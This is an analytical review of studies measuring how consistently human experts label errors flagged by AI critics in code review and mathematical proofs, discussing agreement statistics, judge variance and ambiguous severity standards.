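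Other totals in the study make the assumptions look less plausible. Pereira and colleagues also gave the 60 comments to their language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It matched all three experts on 17 comments and exactly two of them on 26. On 38 comments, exactly one of the four (the three experts and the model) disagreed with the rest. An expert was the one who disagreed on 26 of those, so the model was on the other 12. The experts were therefore unanimous on 29 comments, the 17 where the model agreed with them and the 12 where it didn't.

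The two experts who agreed least, A and C, also agreed on 29 of the 60 comments (48%). The third expert, B, must have agreed with them on all 29. The totals also show that no comment received three different labels, because the model would then have matched exactly one expert, and it never did. B was therefore in the majority on all 60 comments.

This pattern would be very unlikely if the experts were equally good and made independent mistakes. There were 31 comments with one dissenting expert, and the chance that one of the three would never be the dissenter is about 1 in 100,000. B being better than the others would not fully explain the pattern. If B was always right, A was wrong on 15 or 16 comments and C on about as many, so independent mistakes would have fallen on the same comment about four times, but A and C were never wrong together.

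A more likely explanation is that A and C had different standards and B's were in between. If A accepts almost any true remark as a Valid Suggestion, C dismisses everything minor as Noise, and B is moderately strict, then A and C will often disagree and B will always side with one of them. One of A and C concentrated their verdicts on fewer labels than anyone else, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If it is correct, the 65% and 86% are not really estimates of how often the experts were right.

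A majority vote among three experts should cancel out individual mistakes, but here it matched B's labels exactly, so scoring a critic against the majority is the same as scoring it against B alone.

### The model judge's agreement with the experts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 43 of the 60 comments, or 71.7%. This is close to the agreement between the better-matched experts, but it measures how well a model reproduces human labels rather than how well people agree with each other.

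The model matched the experts on 17 of the 29 comments where they were unanimous (59%), but sided with the majority on 26 of the 31 where they split (84%). This is odd, because automatic judges usually do better where people agree. The sample is small and part of the difference may be chance, but hard cases can't explain all of the model's disagreements with the experts. Pereira and colleagues report that in most of these disagreements, the model called a Bug Hit a Valid Suggestion.

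The study's other weakness is its size, since it covers only 60 of the roughly 1,600 comments the reviewer wrote. Pereira and colleagues argue that 60 are enough because their results stop changing once they sample 50 or more of them. But they drew every sample from the same 60 comments, so the results had to settle as the samples approached the full set. A different set of 60 comments or three different experts could give different results.

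### Known defects and useful comments

Pereira and colleagues score AI reviewers in two ways:

known-defect detection rate = pull requests where a comment identifies the known bug / all pull requests

usefulness rate = (Bug Hits + Valid Suggestions) / all comments.

The detection rate is a form of recall that covers one bug per pull request. If a reviewer finds a different bug, it counts as a Valid Suggestion and does not raise the detection rate.

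The usefulness rate resembles precision but isn't the share of flagged errors that are real. A Valid Suggestion can be advice about style, and Noise includes both hallucinated errors and true remarks that nobody needs. Under the standard instructions, model judges should also choose Noise only if a comment is really annoying or unhelpful, so a mistaken but inoffensive comment might pass as valid.

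Usefulness depends much more on opinion. Three model judges classified the same comments, and the results for three of the AI reviewers show how far their standards differed:

| AI reviewer | Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Known defects detected | 32.2% | 34.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Useful comments | 89.5% | 99.4% | 80.4% |
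| GPT-5-mini | Known defects detected | 28.2% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Useful comments | 78.5% | 97.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Known defects detected | 19.5% | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Useful comments | 75.2% | 92.0% | 38.7% |

Changing the judge shifts GPT-5-mini's detection rate by 9 percentage points and its usefulness rate by 56. DeepSeek V4 Flash rates most of GPT-5-mini's comments as not useful, while GPT-5.4 rates nearly all of them as useful. Because these judges are models, the spread doesn't measure human disagreement, but it does show how much a usefulness rate can change when judges draw the line between a minor suggestion and noise differently. A and C may well have disagreed about where to draw that line.

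The detection rate still depends on judgement. A judge has to decide whether a vague comment about a function identifies the bug in it, using a bug description written by a model. The choice of judge also changes which reviewer comes first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks GPT-5.2 above GPT-5-mini, while the other two judges rank it below, but the margins of error are too wide for any of these rankings to be secure.

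The detection rate alone is also an incomplete measure of a critic. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, yet the judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful on average. It may be a poor critic that makes comments that are easy to agree with, or it may report real problems that nobody had recorded. To find out which, experts have to assess the comments, and they disagree in those assessments.

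### Higher agreement in other code-review studies

Two other benchmarks report higher agreement between people. In both, a language model prepared the list of errors from human reviewers' comments on real pull requests, and people then checked it.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each review discussion three times, each time extracting "change-actions", which consist of a problem, its location and a proposed solution. The researchers kept a pull request only if the three results were consistent. Human annotators agreed moderately on the change-actions (kappa of 0.66), which Zeng and colleagues link to the ambiguity of the task.

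Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.87 in *From Static to Dynamic*. Their benchmark, MCR-Bench, contains 2,269 code reviews in which developers revised their code in response to comments, often several times. A language model wrote a "defect card" for each problem a reviewer raised, recording the problem and whether later changes resolved it. For each review, two developers from a group of six independently checked the cards, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. All six had more than five years of programming experience.

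If each check is a yes-or-no verdict and both developers say yes equally often, a kappa of 0.87 means they agreed at least 93.5% of the time. That is far above the 48% to 75% in the study of 60 comments, but the developers had an easier task. They could read the exchange between the original reviewer and the code's author, and mostly had to confirm that a card described it correctly rather than judge whether an unfamiliar claim about the code was true. Seeing a finished card may also have made both developers more likely to accept it.

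The selection of cases probably raised agreement further. Zheng and colleagues ran the model three times on each review and discarded the review if the cards differed, which they acknowledge may have removed particularly difficult cases. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because Zeng and colleagues filtered their pull requests in a similar way and still measured agreement of 0.66.

Experts can agree that a card is accurate but disagree about whether the problem matters. About 47% of the defects in MCR-Bench are trivial or minor, and the trivial ones include misspellings and misaligned text. Two developers can agree, for example, that a reviewer asked for a clearer variable name but disagree about whether the request was worth making. The same complaint could count as a defect in MCR-Bench, a Valid Suggestion to one of the three Nutanix developers, and a nitpick to an OpenAI contractor.

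This uncertainty also affects models' scores on the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues had the models' false alarms examined by four experienced programmers, who attributed 27.8% of them to "over-reviewing", in which a model presents an optional suggestion or a speculative worry as a defect. Someone with a broader idea of what counts as a defect would accept some of these reports, which would raise the models' precision.

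### Agreement between models and people

Papers on code review often report how well a model's verdicts match human ones, and a hurried reader may mistake this for agreement between experts. The table keeps the two apart:

| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement between a model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | 48% to 75% on the label for a comment | 71.7% with the majority label |
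| Zeng and colleagues | Kappa of 0.66 on change-actions | About 90% on whether a review covers a listed problem |
| Zheng and colleagues | Kappa of 0.87 on defect cards | Weighted kappa of up to 0.73 on how many listed defects a model found |

The 90% figure, the only one of the two that Zeng and colleagues mention in their abstract, comes from an easier task, in which the model is given a list of problems and checks whether a review mentions them. The kappa of 0.66 measures how well the human annotators agreed on the list itself. A model could match reviews to the list perfectly and still produce misleading scores if the list contained complaints that other experts would reject.

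The choice of automatic measure matters even when the list is fixed. Zheng and colleagues compared several measures with the verdicts of four senior developers, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement with the developers was 0.27 for BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, and 0.73 for asking GPT-5.2 Pro whether a comment identified a particular defect.

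*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model judge on a related task, checking whether a software project written by an AI agent breaks the rules of the assignment, for example by using a forbidden library. Several people reviewed the same projects, and the model matched their majority verdict 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures don't show how often the reviewers agreed with each other, because a majority verdict can come from either a unanimous or a split vote.

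## How often do experts agree about errors reported in mathematics?

Mathematicians sometimes agree about errors more often than programmers do, as one might expect, since a step in a proof either follows or it doesn't. In one large study, experienced competition judges gave the same verdict on about 90% of AI-written proofs. Experts agree much less about where a solution goes wrong. An early study of that question discarded about 30% of its solutions because too few annotators agreed.

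Most of the studies asked experts either to find the first wrong step in a solution or to decide whether a whole proof was acceptable. Judging an error that a critic has already flagged is a somewhat different task, so the results apply to it only partly.

### Finding an error and judging a flagged one

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a model's solution to the problem of finding the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then incorrectly treats cos θ as equal to cos(180° − θ), leaving out a minus sign, and gets cos 28°. The correct answer is n = 152.

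An expert who has to find the first wrong step must check the steps in order and name the third one. An expert who grades the whole solution only has to reject it, and can do that by noticing that 28 doesn't work. An expert who judges a flagged error starts from the critic's claim. If the critic says the cosine identity is false, the expert can test it by substituting θ = 0, which gives 1 = −1.

Annotators may disagree less about whether a reported error is real than about which step is the first wrong one, because checking a claim is usually easier than searching for an error. Suppose a solution skips a necessary justification in step 3 and makes a false statement in step 5. One annotator names step 3, and the other overlooks the gap and names step 5. This counts as a disagreement in the study, but both annotators might accept either error if a critic pointed it out. They might also both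 accept a false report because the critic explained it well, which would increase their agreement but not their accuracy.

Critics also flag errors that aren't covered by a label marking only the first error. For example, a critic could object to the last line of the cosine solution because 28 is the wrong answer, even though that line follows from the one before. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues note that the correctness of steps after the first error is debatable, so they ask only for the first error. Experts who score a critic's full output have to decide how to score such objections.

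Experts who agree on the verdict for a whole proof may still disagree about particular errors. If two experts reject a proof for entirely different reasons, they might disagree about every error a critic flags. They may also agree on every flaw but give different verdicts because one has a stricter standard.

### Agreement on the first wrong step

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition- or Olympiad-level problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve openly available models wrote the solutions, and another model divided them into steps of similar scope.

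The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. Even so, they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions but told them to still check each step of the model's solution. A step counted as wrong if it contained a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misunderstood concept, or if it left out a necessary justification. Annotators could also use their own judgement about errors outside this list.

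Three annotators first judged each solution. If they didn't all name the same step, or all call the solution correct, the researchers added a fourth annotator and then a fifth, stopping as soon as three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, they discarded the solution. The table shows how often the first three annotators were unanimous about the solutions that remained:

| Problem collection | Solutions with an error | Correct solutions |
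|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement falls as the problems get harder. It is also much lower for solutions with an error, partly because annotators who think a solution is wrong must also choose which step to name, and the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions have 8.6 steps on average. Two annotators who reject a solution but name neighbouring steps count as disagreeing, so the 47.8% agreement on these solutions doesn't mean that annotators disagreed about whether the rest contained an error.

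Three people are also less likely to all agree than two are. If a fourth annotator was enough to settle where the error was, exactly one of the three pairs among the first three annotators had agreed. If a fifth was needed, either one pair had agreed or none had. So two of the first three annotators, picked at random, would have agreed on 56% to 65% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions and 74% to 78% of the erroneous GSM8K ones.

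### What the discarded solutions would change

All of these figures leave out the solutions on which no three annotators agreed, so they overstate agreement on the full set. The first three annotators were unanimous on about 66% of the 3,400 remaining solutions. They were almost never unanimous on a discarded solution, because agreement among three annotators was enough to keep a solution. If the remaining solutions are 70% of those annotated, the first three were unanimous on about 46% of the full set. By the same reasoning, two annotators would have agreed on between 50% and 64% of it.

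The effect on erroneous solutions could be even larger. The 30% is an overall rate, so it doesn't show how many of the discarded solutions contained errors. If all of them did, the first three annotators were unanimous on only about a third of all erroneous solutions, compared with 54% of those that remained. The actual share is probably between these two figures, because some of the discarded solutions may have been sound ones that annotators disagreed about.

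Discarding disputed solutions also affects what a critic's score means, since the score covers only errors that experts could agree on.

Some agreed labels were also wrong. The researchers removed a further group of solutions, fewer than 1%, in which the annotators found no error but the final answer didn't match the reference. Unless the reference was wrong, three experts had missed the same error despite having the correct answer. This check couldn't detect shared mistakes about solutions whose final answers were correct. The annotators found a wrong step in 51.8% of such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, but in only 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems.

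### Agreement on whether an answer is correct

Annotators agree more when they don't have to locate the error. In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of annotators with graduate training in science or engineering judge 2,000 AI-written answers to mathematics questions. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for groups of raters), was 0.87 for answers to easier questions based on GSM8K and 0.76 for answers to harder ones based on MATH. If the annotators rejected answers at about the same rate as in the final labels, they agreed on roughly 96% of answers to the easier questions and 89% of answers to the harder ones.

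The annotators also classified each error as one of expression, logic or computation. Kappa was between 0.70 and 0.91, depending on the type and difficulty, so they usually agreed about the kind of error. This is encouraging because critics' reports often describe the error as well as its location.

However, Liang and colleagues kept only answers with at most one typical type of error. A real solution may contain both a miscalculation and a logical gap, and annotators could reasonably disagree about which one invalidates it. They also excluded the work of annotators whose accuracy fell below 90% after expert review. This is sensible when building a dataset, but it may make agreement look higher than it would be among equally qualified people who were not screened this way.

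### Agreement on competition proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 5,062 proofs by six AI models, mostly of problems from high-school competitions. Its 13 judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They labelled each proof correct or incorrect and explained why, with an official solution to consult where one was available.

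Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and gave the same verdict on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues use the two-label formula to estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. With sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.5%. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a perfect critic that only labeled each proof correct or incorrect would score about 95% against one judge's labels.

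The study uses the 90.4% as the human baseline for AI judges. GPT-5's majority answer over five attempts matched the labels 90.8% of the time, which the researchers describe as on a par with people. The two figures come from different sets of proofs. A better AI judge could score about four points above the human baseline.

High agreement on these proofs depends partly on detailed rules about which gaps are acceptable. Judges had to accept a proof if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points in a competition. A proof could therefore pass with a small, easily fixed miscalculation, a missing edge case that is easy to settle, or a skipped step that needs little reasoning. Judges had to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, or generalised from a pattern without proving it. A proof could cite only theorems that a judge could readily find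 online.

Under these rules, a proof labelled correct may still contain real errors. Suppose a proof about all positive integers n fails when n = 1, and one line would repair it. A judge should accept the proof. A critic that reports the missing case has found a real error, though perhaps a nitpick. A benchmark that only records "correct" for the proof would count that report as a false alarm. The 90.4% agreement on verdicts is weak evidence of whether two judges would agree on how to classify the report.

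Judges can disagree about whether a skipped step needs little reasoning or was treated as trivial when it isn't obvious. Four experienced judges first tried the rules on about 300 proofs, and the researchers then revised the wording. A coordinator continued to review disagreements during the main study. Most of the remaining disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so clearer rules could not have prevented them.

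### Uncertain judges and AI-written summaries

Judges in the Open Proof Corpus could mark a verdict as uncertain, and they did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs. Roughly 5% of verdicts were probably wrong, so even if every uncertain verdict was a mistake, at least two fifths of the mistakes were in verdicts that judges had not marked as uncertain. Removing the uncertain verdicts would therefore leave many wrong labels in place.

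Judges could also decline to grade a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted. The 3% doesn't include these abstentions. A declined proof has no second verdict to compare, so if judges mostly declined the hardest proofs, the 90.4% is too high for AI-written proofs in general.

After several hundred proofs, the researchers gave the judges an AI critic, o4-mini, which summarised each proof and listed up to four possible problems without giving a verdict. They instructed it to report anything it was unsure about. Judges said the critic made them faster and better at finding errors. They were now judging flagged errors as well as looking for their own, so this part of the study is unusually close to how people use a critic.

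The summaries could lead judges to accept the model's output uncritically. To check for this, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after introducing the summaries. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had not biased the judges.

I don't think the check can support so firm a conclusion. If the judges graded 500 proofs without summaries and about 4,500 with them, the check could easily have missed a change of three percentage points, which would matter when only about 5% of labels are wrong. The researchers also adjusted the mix of problems during the work, which could have hidden a change or produced one. A stronger test would randomly choose which judges see the summary of a given proof. It would also show whether summaries raise agreement just by pointing both judges to the same suspected errors.

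The researchers did leave the summaries out when they compared ways of using o4-mini to select the best of several proofs. Even a small bias towards o4-mini's assessments could have made its selections in that comparison look better than they were.

### Graduate-level proofs

For more advanced mathematics, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, asked three experienced university teachers to grade proofs in graph theory. Five models each attempted 11 problems, both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The teachers saw a reference solution but not the model's name. They scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and each teacher then converted their own scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect.

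| Pair of experts | Kappa, problem only | Kappa, step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The large drop in agreement, from 0.77 to 0.48, comes from one pair of experts, and agreement between experts 1 and 3 rose. Nader and colleagues attribute the drop to the experts' different views of partial credit. This is plausible, because one expert may count a score of 0.5 as "correct" while another counts it as "incorrect". But it doesn't explain why the instruction would lower agreement for one pair and raise it for another.

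Chance may explain much of the difference between the two kappas. Each condition had only 55 proofs, and the experts accepted about a quarter of them on average. If each expert in the pair accepted about that share, a kappa of 0.77 means they agreed on about 50 proofs, and 0.48 means about 44. The margins of error are roughly ±0.20 and ±0.28, so the two ranges overlap.

The formula for three experts gives equally unstable results on these figures. Expert 3 comes out as the least accurate of the three with the problem alone, at about 90%, but as the most accurate with the step-by-step instruction, at about 98%. The expert is unlikely to have improved so much between two sets of proofs of the same theorems. More likely, 55 proofs are too few to rank the experts.

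The length of the proofs may have made grading harder. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote an average of 3,976 words per proof when given only the problem and 7,611 with the step-by-step instruction. The graders reported difficulty finding the main argument. Experts who check a flagged error in such a proof would have less to read, unless the error depends on something thousands of words earlier.

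Proof grading can involve fine distinctions. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts scored more than 1,300 AI-written proofs in university mathematics on a six-level scale. A score of 0.9 means the proof fails to explain something, and 0.75 means it contains a small error. Only proofs that score at least 0.9 pass.

One problem concerns a graph in which every set of exactly half the vertices is guaranteed to have many neighbours. A proof may apply this guarantee to a larger set without explaining why it can. The repair takes one line, since a larger set contains a set of the right size and has at least as many neighbours. Under the grading guide, the proof gets 0.9 if the writer clearly intended this repair, but 0.75 if the writer seems to have assumed that the guarantee covers larger sets directly. A critic that flags the missing line is right in either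 case, but two graders who agree on what is missing can still disagree about whether the proof passes, because they have to guess what the writer meant.

Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Gonzalez and colleagues compared the resulting scores with those of AI judges and found a correlation of 0.69 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Like the model-to-human figures for code review, this correlation doesn't show how often the experts agreed with each other. Consensus grades don't show this either. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), for example, experts discussed differences of more than one point to reach a consensus.

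### Agreement about faulty logic

The figures closest to a critic's task come from *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems. Several mathematicians independently graded answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. They scored the overall progress of each solution and answered yes-or-no questions about it.

Graders often agreed that an attempt had failed without agreeing on what was wrong with it. They agreed 93.7% of the time about whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time about whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Their progress scores, from 0 to 3, matched exactly in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point in 89.6%.

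Some of the disagreement arose because one grader didn't know that a published result cited in the solution existed and applied, and so marked the solution wrong. Experts could easily disagree for the same reason when a critic wrongly reports that a theorem doesn't exist or doesn't apply. A specialist would reject the report, but a capable mathematician from a neighbouring field might accept it.

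The researchers expect fewer such mistakes from the primary graders, who know the subject of their own questions better. If so, a perfect critic judged against the primary grader could score anywhere from about 79%, if the two graders are equally accurate, to 100%, if the primary grader is always right.

Even here, the graders were deciding whether a solution contained faulty logic anywhere, rather than whether a reported error was real. A critic would have pointed to a passage and explained the fault, which might have resolved some disagreements, especially where one grader had missed the error. It would not have helped a grader who didn't know the cited theorem, unless the grader looked it up.

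### Comparing the studies

| Study | Task | Annotators | Statistic | Value | Disputed items removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Zhang and colleagues | Find the first wrong step | Three to five people with doctoral-level expertise | First three unanimous | 47.8% to 66.7% with an error; 80.1% to 95.9% without | Yes, about 30% |
| Liang and colleagues | Decide whether an answer is correct | Two trained graduates | Fleiss' kappa | 0.87 easier; 0.76 harder | Experts settled disputes, but answers with several types of error were excluded |
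| Dekoninck and colleagues | Accept or reject a competition proof | Two judges with Olympiad experience | Percentage agreement | 90.4% | No, but judges could abstain |
| Nader and colleagues | Accept or reject a graduate-level proof | Three university teachers | Cohen's kappa for each pair | 0.48 to 0.83 | No, but ambiguous problems were excluded beforehand |
| *IMProofBench* | Say whether a solution contains incorrect logic | Pairs of mathematicians | Percentage agreement | 66.7% | No |

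The numbers in the fifth column can't be used to rank the studies, because some are percentages of agreement and others are kappas. Judges of competition proofs agreed 90.4% of the time, while experts 1 and 2 reached a kappa of 0.77 on graduate-level graph theory proofs. If the pairs of competition judges accepted proofs about as often as judges did in the whole corpus (43%), their kappa was about 0.80. If experts 1 and 2 each accepted about a quarter of the graph theory proofs, they agreed on about 91% of them. Under these assumptions, the two results are nearly the same on either measure.

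Unanimity rates also need converting before they can be compared with pairwise agreement. If pairs of judges agree on 90.4% of yes-or-no verdicts, three judges will all agree on only about 86%. That is still well above the figures for erroneous solutions in ProcessBench, partly because those annotators had to name a step. The problems, the annotators' expertise and the removal of disputed solutions also differ, and no formula can correct for these differences.

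The choice of grading scale can change agreement even when the experts and the proofs stay the same. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes IMO-GradingBench, which groups scores out of 7 into four categories: 7, 6 to 4, 3 to 1, and 0. Two graders who gave a proof 6 and 4 would agree under this scheme, while two who gave it 4 and 3 would disagree, although their scores are closer. The table omits the benchmark's best result, 54.0%, because it is the share of proofs that a model, o3, put in the same category as the human grade. o3 had no reference solution or grading guide.

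## Do experts disagree because one is mistaken or because the question is unclear?

Experts disagree for both reasons, and it's impossible to tell which from an agreement rate alone. If two experts disagree about a flagged error because one overlooked a line of code, there is a right answer, and a more careful expert would find it. If they disagree because nobody said whether minor faults count, more care won't help. The earlier calculations of the measurement ceiling treat every disagreement as somebody's mistake, so they can be wrong when the question is unclear.

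### Four disagreements about one function

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that returns the average of a list of temperature readings, and the model writes this:

```python
def average(readings):
    total = 0
    for r in readings[1:]:
        total += r
    return total / len(readings)
```

Experts may disagree because one of them missed something. A critic correctly reports that the loop skips the first reading. Python counts list positions from 0, so `readings[1:]` starts at the second reading. An expert who forgets this will reject the report. But `average([10, 20])` returns 10 instead of 15, so the rejection is a label error.

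Experts may also agree that a flaw exists but disagree about whether it matters. An AI critic reviewing code that averages thermometer readings might report that adding decimal numbers one at a time lets rounding errors build up. The report is correct, since ten readings of 0.1 average to 0.09999999999999999 instead of 0.1. One expert might call it a nitpick because no thermometer is that precise. Another, who has seen the same practice spoil a long simulation, might accept it as a real error.

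Experts sometimes disagree because they assume different requirements. The function crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. One expert assumes that the rest of the program never passes it an empty list, and the other assumes that it has to handle any list. The task doesn't specify which assumption is correct, just as the file-access task didn't specify whether the returned file had to be writable.

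Finally, experts may agree that something is wrong but place it differently. Suppose the critic notices that the function divides by one more reading than it adds up, but blames the last line. One expert accepts the report because it identifies the mismatch. The other rejects it because the last line is fine and the loop needs changing. (If the programmer changed the last line to divide by one less, `average([10, 20])` would return 20, which is still wrong.)

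Only the case of the overlooked slice is clearly a label error. In the other cases, both experts may understand the program perfectly. Their verdicts will conflict until someone decides how serious an error must be, what the function must handle, and whether a critic has to locate the faulty line or only describe the fault.

A single yes-or-no label doesn't show whether experts disagree because one is mistaken or because the question is unclear. More specific questions help. For CriticGPT, OpenAI's contractors answered separate questions about nitpicks and fake problems. Two experts who disagree about whether a rounding error matters can still agree that it is real.

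Written rules help too. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes a severity policy for checking proofs. The checker should ignore obvious typos, routine algebra that a competent reader can fill in, and errors in side remarks. It should report a gap if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it in by standard methods.

This policy would settle many disputes, but not all. Suppose a proof by induction that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 never checks the case n = 1. Any competent reader can check that case, so under the general rule, the checker should ignore the gap. But the policy also lists a missing base case as an example of an error to report, so two experts could follow the policy carefully and reach opposite verdicts.

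### Teaching assistants and a model grade the same proofs

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, looked at why graders disagreed in a proof-based undergraduate course. They took the hardest proof question from one assignment, which had five parts that built on each other, and randomly sampled 30 students' answers. One of three graduate teaching assistants, one of three undergraduate assistants and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini model graded each answer independently. In that system, two copies of the model graded each answer and a third chose between their grades.

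For each part, the graders picked one item from a list describing the quality of the solution and one from a list describing the quality of the writing. The table shows how often they picked the same item:

| Pair of graders | Solution quality | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistant | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Graduate assistant and model | 67.3% | 82.0% |
| Undergraduate assistant and model | 62.7% | 78.7% |

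The assistants disagreed about solution quality in 20 of 150 cases, and 17 of those disagreements were on two parts of the question. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed an error.

The model disagreed with the assistants in different ways. It often correctly identified a mistake but graded it more harshly than they did, probably because the graders had to decide for themselves whether an error was major or minor. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for not following the instructor's approach.

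The contrast is clearest in the last part of the question, where the two assistants agreed on 28 of the 30 answers but the model agreed with each of them on only 10. If severity were purely a matter of taste, the assistants should have disagreed with each other more. They probably shared a standard, picked up from the course, that the model didn't have. A dispute about severity can therefore have a right answer if the people who set the task share a standard, even an unwritten one.

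These results are only suggestive. Mahinpei and colleagues don't count how many disagreements came from each cause, and the assistants' agreement on solution quality ranges from 77% to 95% within the margin of error. The assistants also came from a single course, so experts without shared habits might disagree much more about severity.

### What better instructions can change

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) faced several kinds of disagreement when they collected verdicts on model-written how-to instructions for *How2Everything*. Annotators compared each set of instructions with a reference and listed any critical failures, meaning faults that would stop someone from achieving the goal or make the instructions unusable.

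In one task, the model wrote instructions for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment. It left out the 30-day wait in which the other owners can decide to buy the share, which is a critical failure. But in instructions for making a terracotta pot as a gift, it is not a critical failure if the gift message differs from the reference.

Agreement was low in the pilots, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.273. Many annotators either treated every difference from the reference as critical or overlooked indisputable failures because the instructions read smoothly. For example, one set of instructions said to cut a board into five equal pieces and later referred to the largest piece. The first group of annotators needed a clearer definition of "critical", while the second needed to read more carefully.

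Chang and colleagues then refined the training materials and added examples of critical failures and acceptable differences. In the final round, which covered 200 sets of instructions, alpha was 0.593. The clearer guidelines probably helped, but the researchers also gave candidates a qualification test and kept the three who did best, which could have raised agreement even with the old guidelines. The annotators were online workers judging everyday tasks, so experts might have agreed more from the start and improved less.

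When agreement also required annotators to place the first failure in the same location, alpha fell to 0.307. This comparison is cleaner because the annotators and instructions were the same and only the definition of agreement changed.

Careful annotators could easily disagree about where the error is, because the model left the 30-day wait out of its instructions. One annotator might point to the step in the reference that mentions the wait, and another to the step in the model's instructions where the sale goes ahead too early.

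Chang and colleagues scored only whether the instructions contained a critical failure. This made their labels more consistent, but a critic would get full credit even if it blamed the wrong step.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with doctoral-level training annotate 888 AI-written proofs, recording the severity of errors as well as their location. ProcessBench annotators stopped at the first error, but these experts continued to the first fatal error, which breaks the overall argument. They also recorded any recoverable errors before it, which a small correction would fix. They flagged an error for discussion if they weren't sure how to classify it.

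One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. Step 5 mixes two conventions for which side of the curve a perpendicular points to, but this can be fixed. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is the shortest curve because a shortest curve would have to be a circle, without a proof that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would show that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because squaring any other positive whole number gives a larger one.

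Experts asked only for the first error could have split between steps 5 and 9, but they don't have to choose when both errors are recorded. Recording both also lets a critic get some credit if it finds the flaw that matters but misses a slip.

Kong and colleagues used these annotations to test whether models reject proofs for the right reasons. They scored each model on valid and invalid proofs separately and combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. These are the results for GPT-5.5-xhigh, an OpenAI model at a high reasoning setting:

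| What the score requires | Valid proofs | Invalid proofs | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right verdict | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| The right verdict, with reasons that match the experts' | 78.9 | 55.1 | 64.9 |

The whole drop comes from invalid proofs, because a model that correctly accepts a proof has no errors to match. The drop would be larger under stricter scoring, because a model that rejects an invalid proof for the wrong reasons still gets half credit. GPT-5.5-xhigh's correct rejections earned about 75% of full credit on average.

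Another model, gpt-oss-120b, did the matching, a step Kong and colleagues call meta-verification. They found that it agreed with experts' assessments 96.7% of the time. The matcher was given the expert annotation and told not to regrade the proof. This is evidence that it can reliably compare two descriptions of an error, but not that a second expert would have recorded the same errors. The experts could also see AI-written assessments while they worked. They were told not to trust these by default, but the assessments may still have influenced what they recorded.

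The two categories don't settle every dispute about severity either. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected valid proofs 95 times, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a substantive error. But a proof counts as correct only if the experts recorded no errors, and their recoverable errors include notation slips and small omitted justifications. A stricter expert might therefore have recorded an error in some of the 94 cases and agreed with the model.

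### Noise or legitimate variation?

These studies fit two views of disagreement. On one view, every flagged error is either real or not, and experts disagree because they sometimes make mistakes. On the other, careful experts can reach different but defensible verdicts.

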